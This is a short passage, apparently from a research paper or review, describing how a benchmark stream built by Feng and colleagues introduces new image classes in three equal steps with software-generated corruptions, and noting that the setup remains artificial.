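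This design is closer to a real stream than a split that changes only the classes, but the stream Feng and colleagues built is still artificial. New classes arrive in three steps of equal size, and software generates the corruptions. Like the simpler splits, it has the advantage that the evaluator knows which images have a new class, a new style or both.
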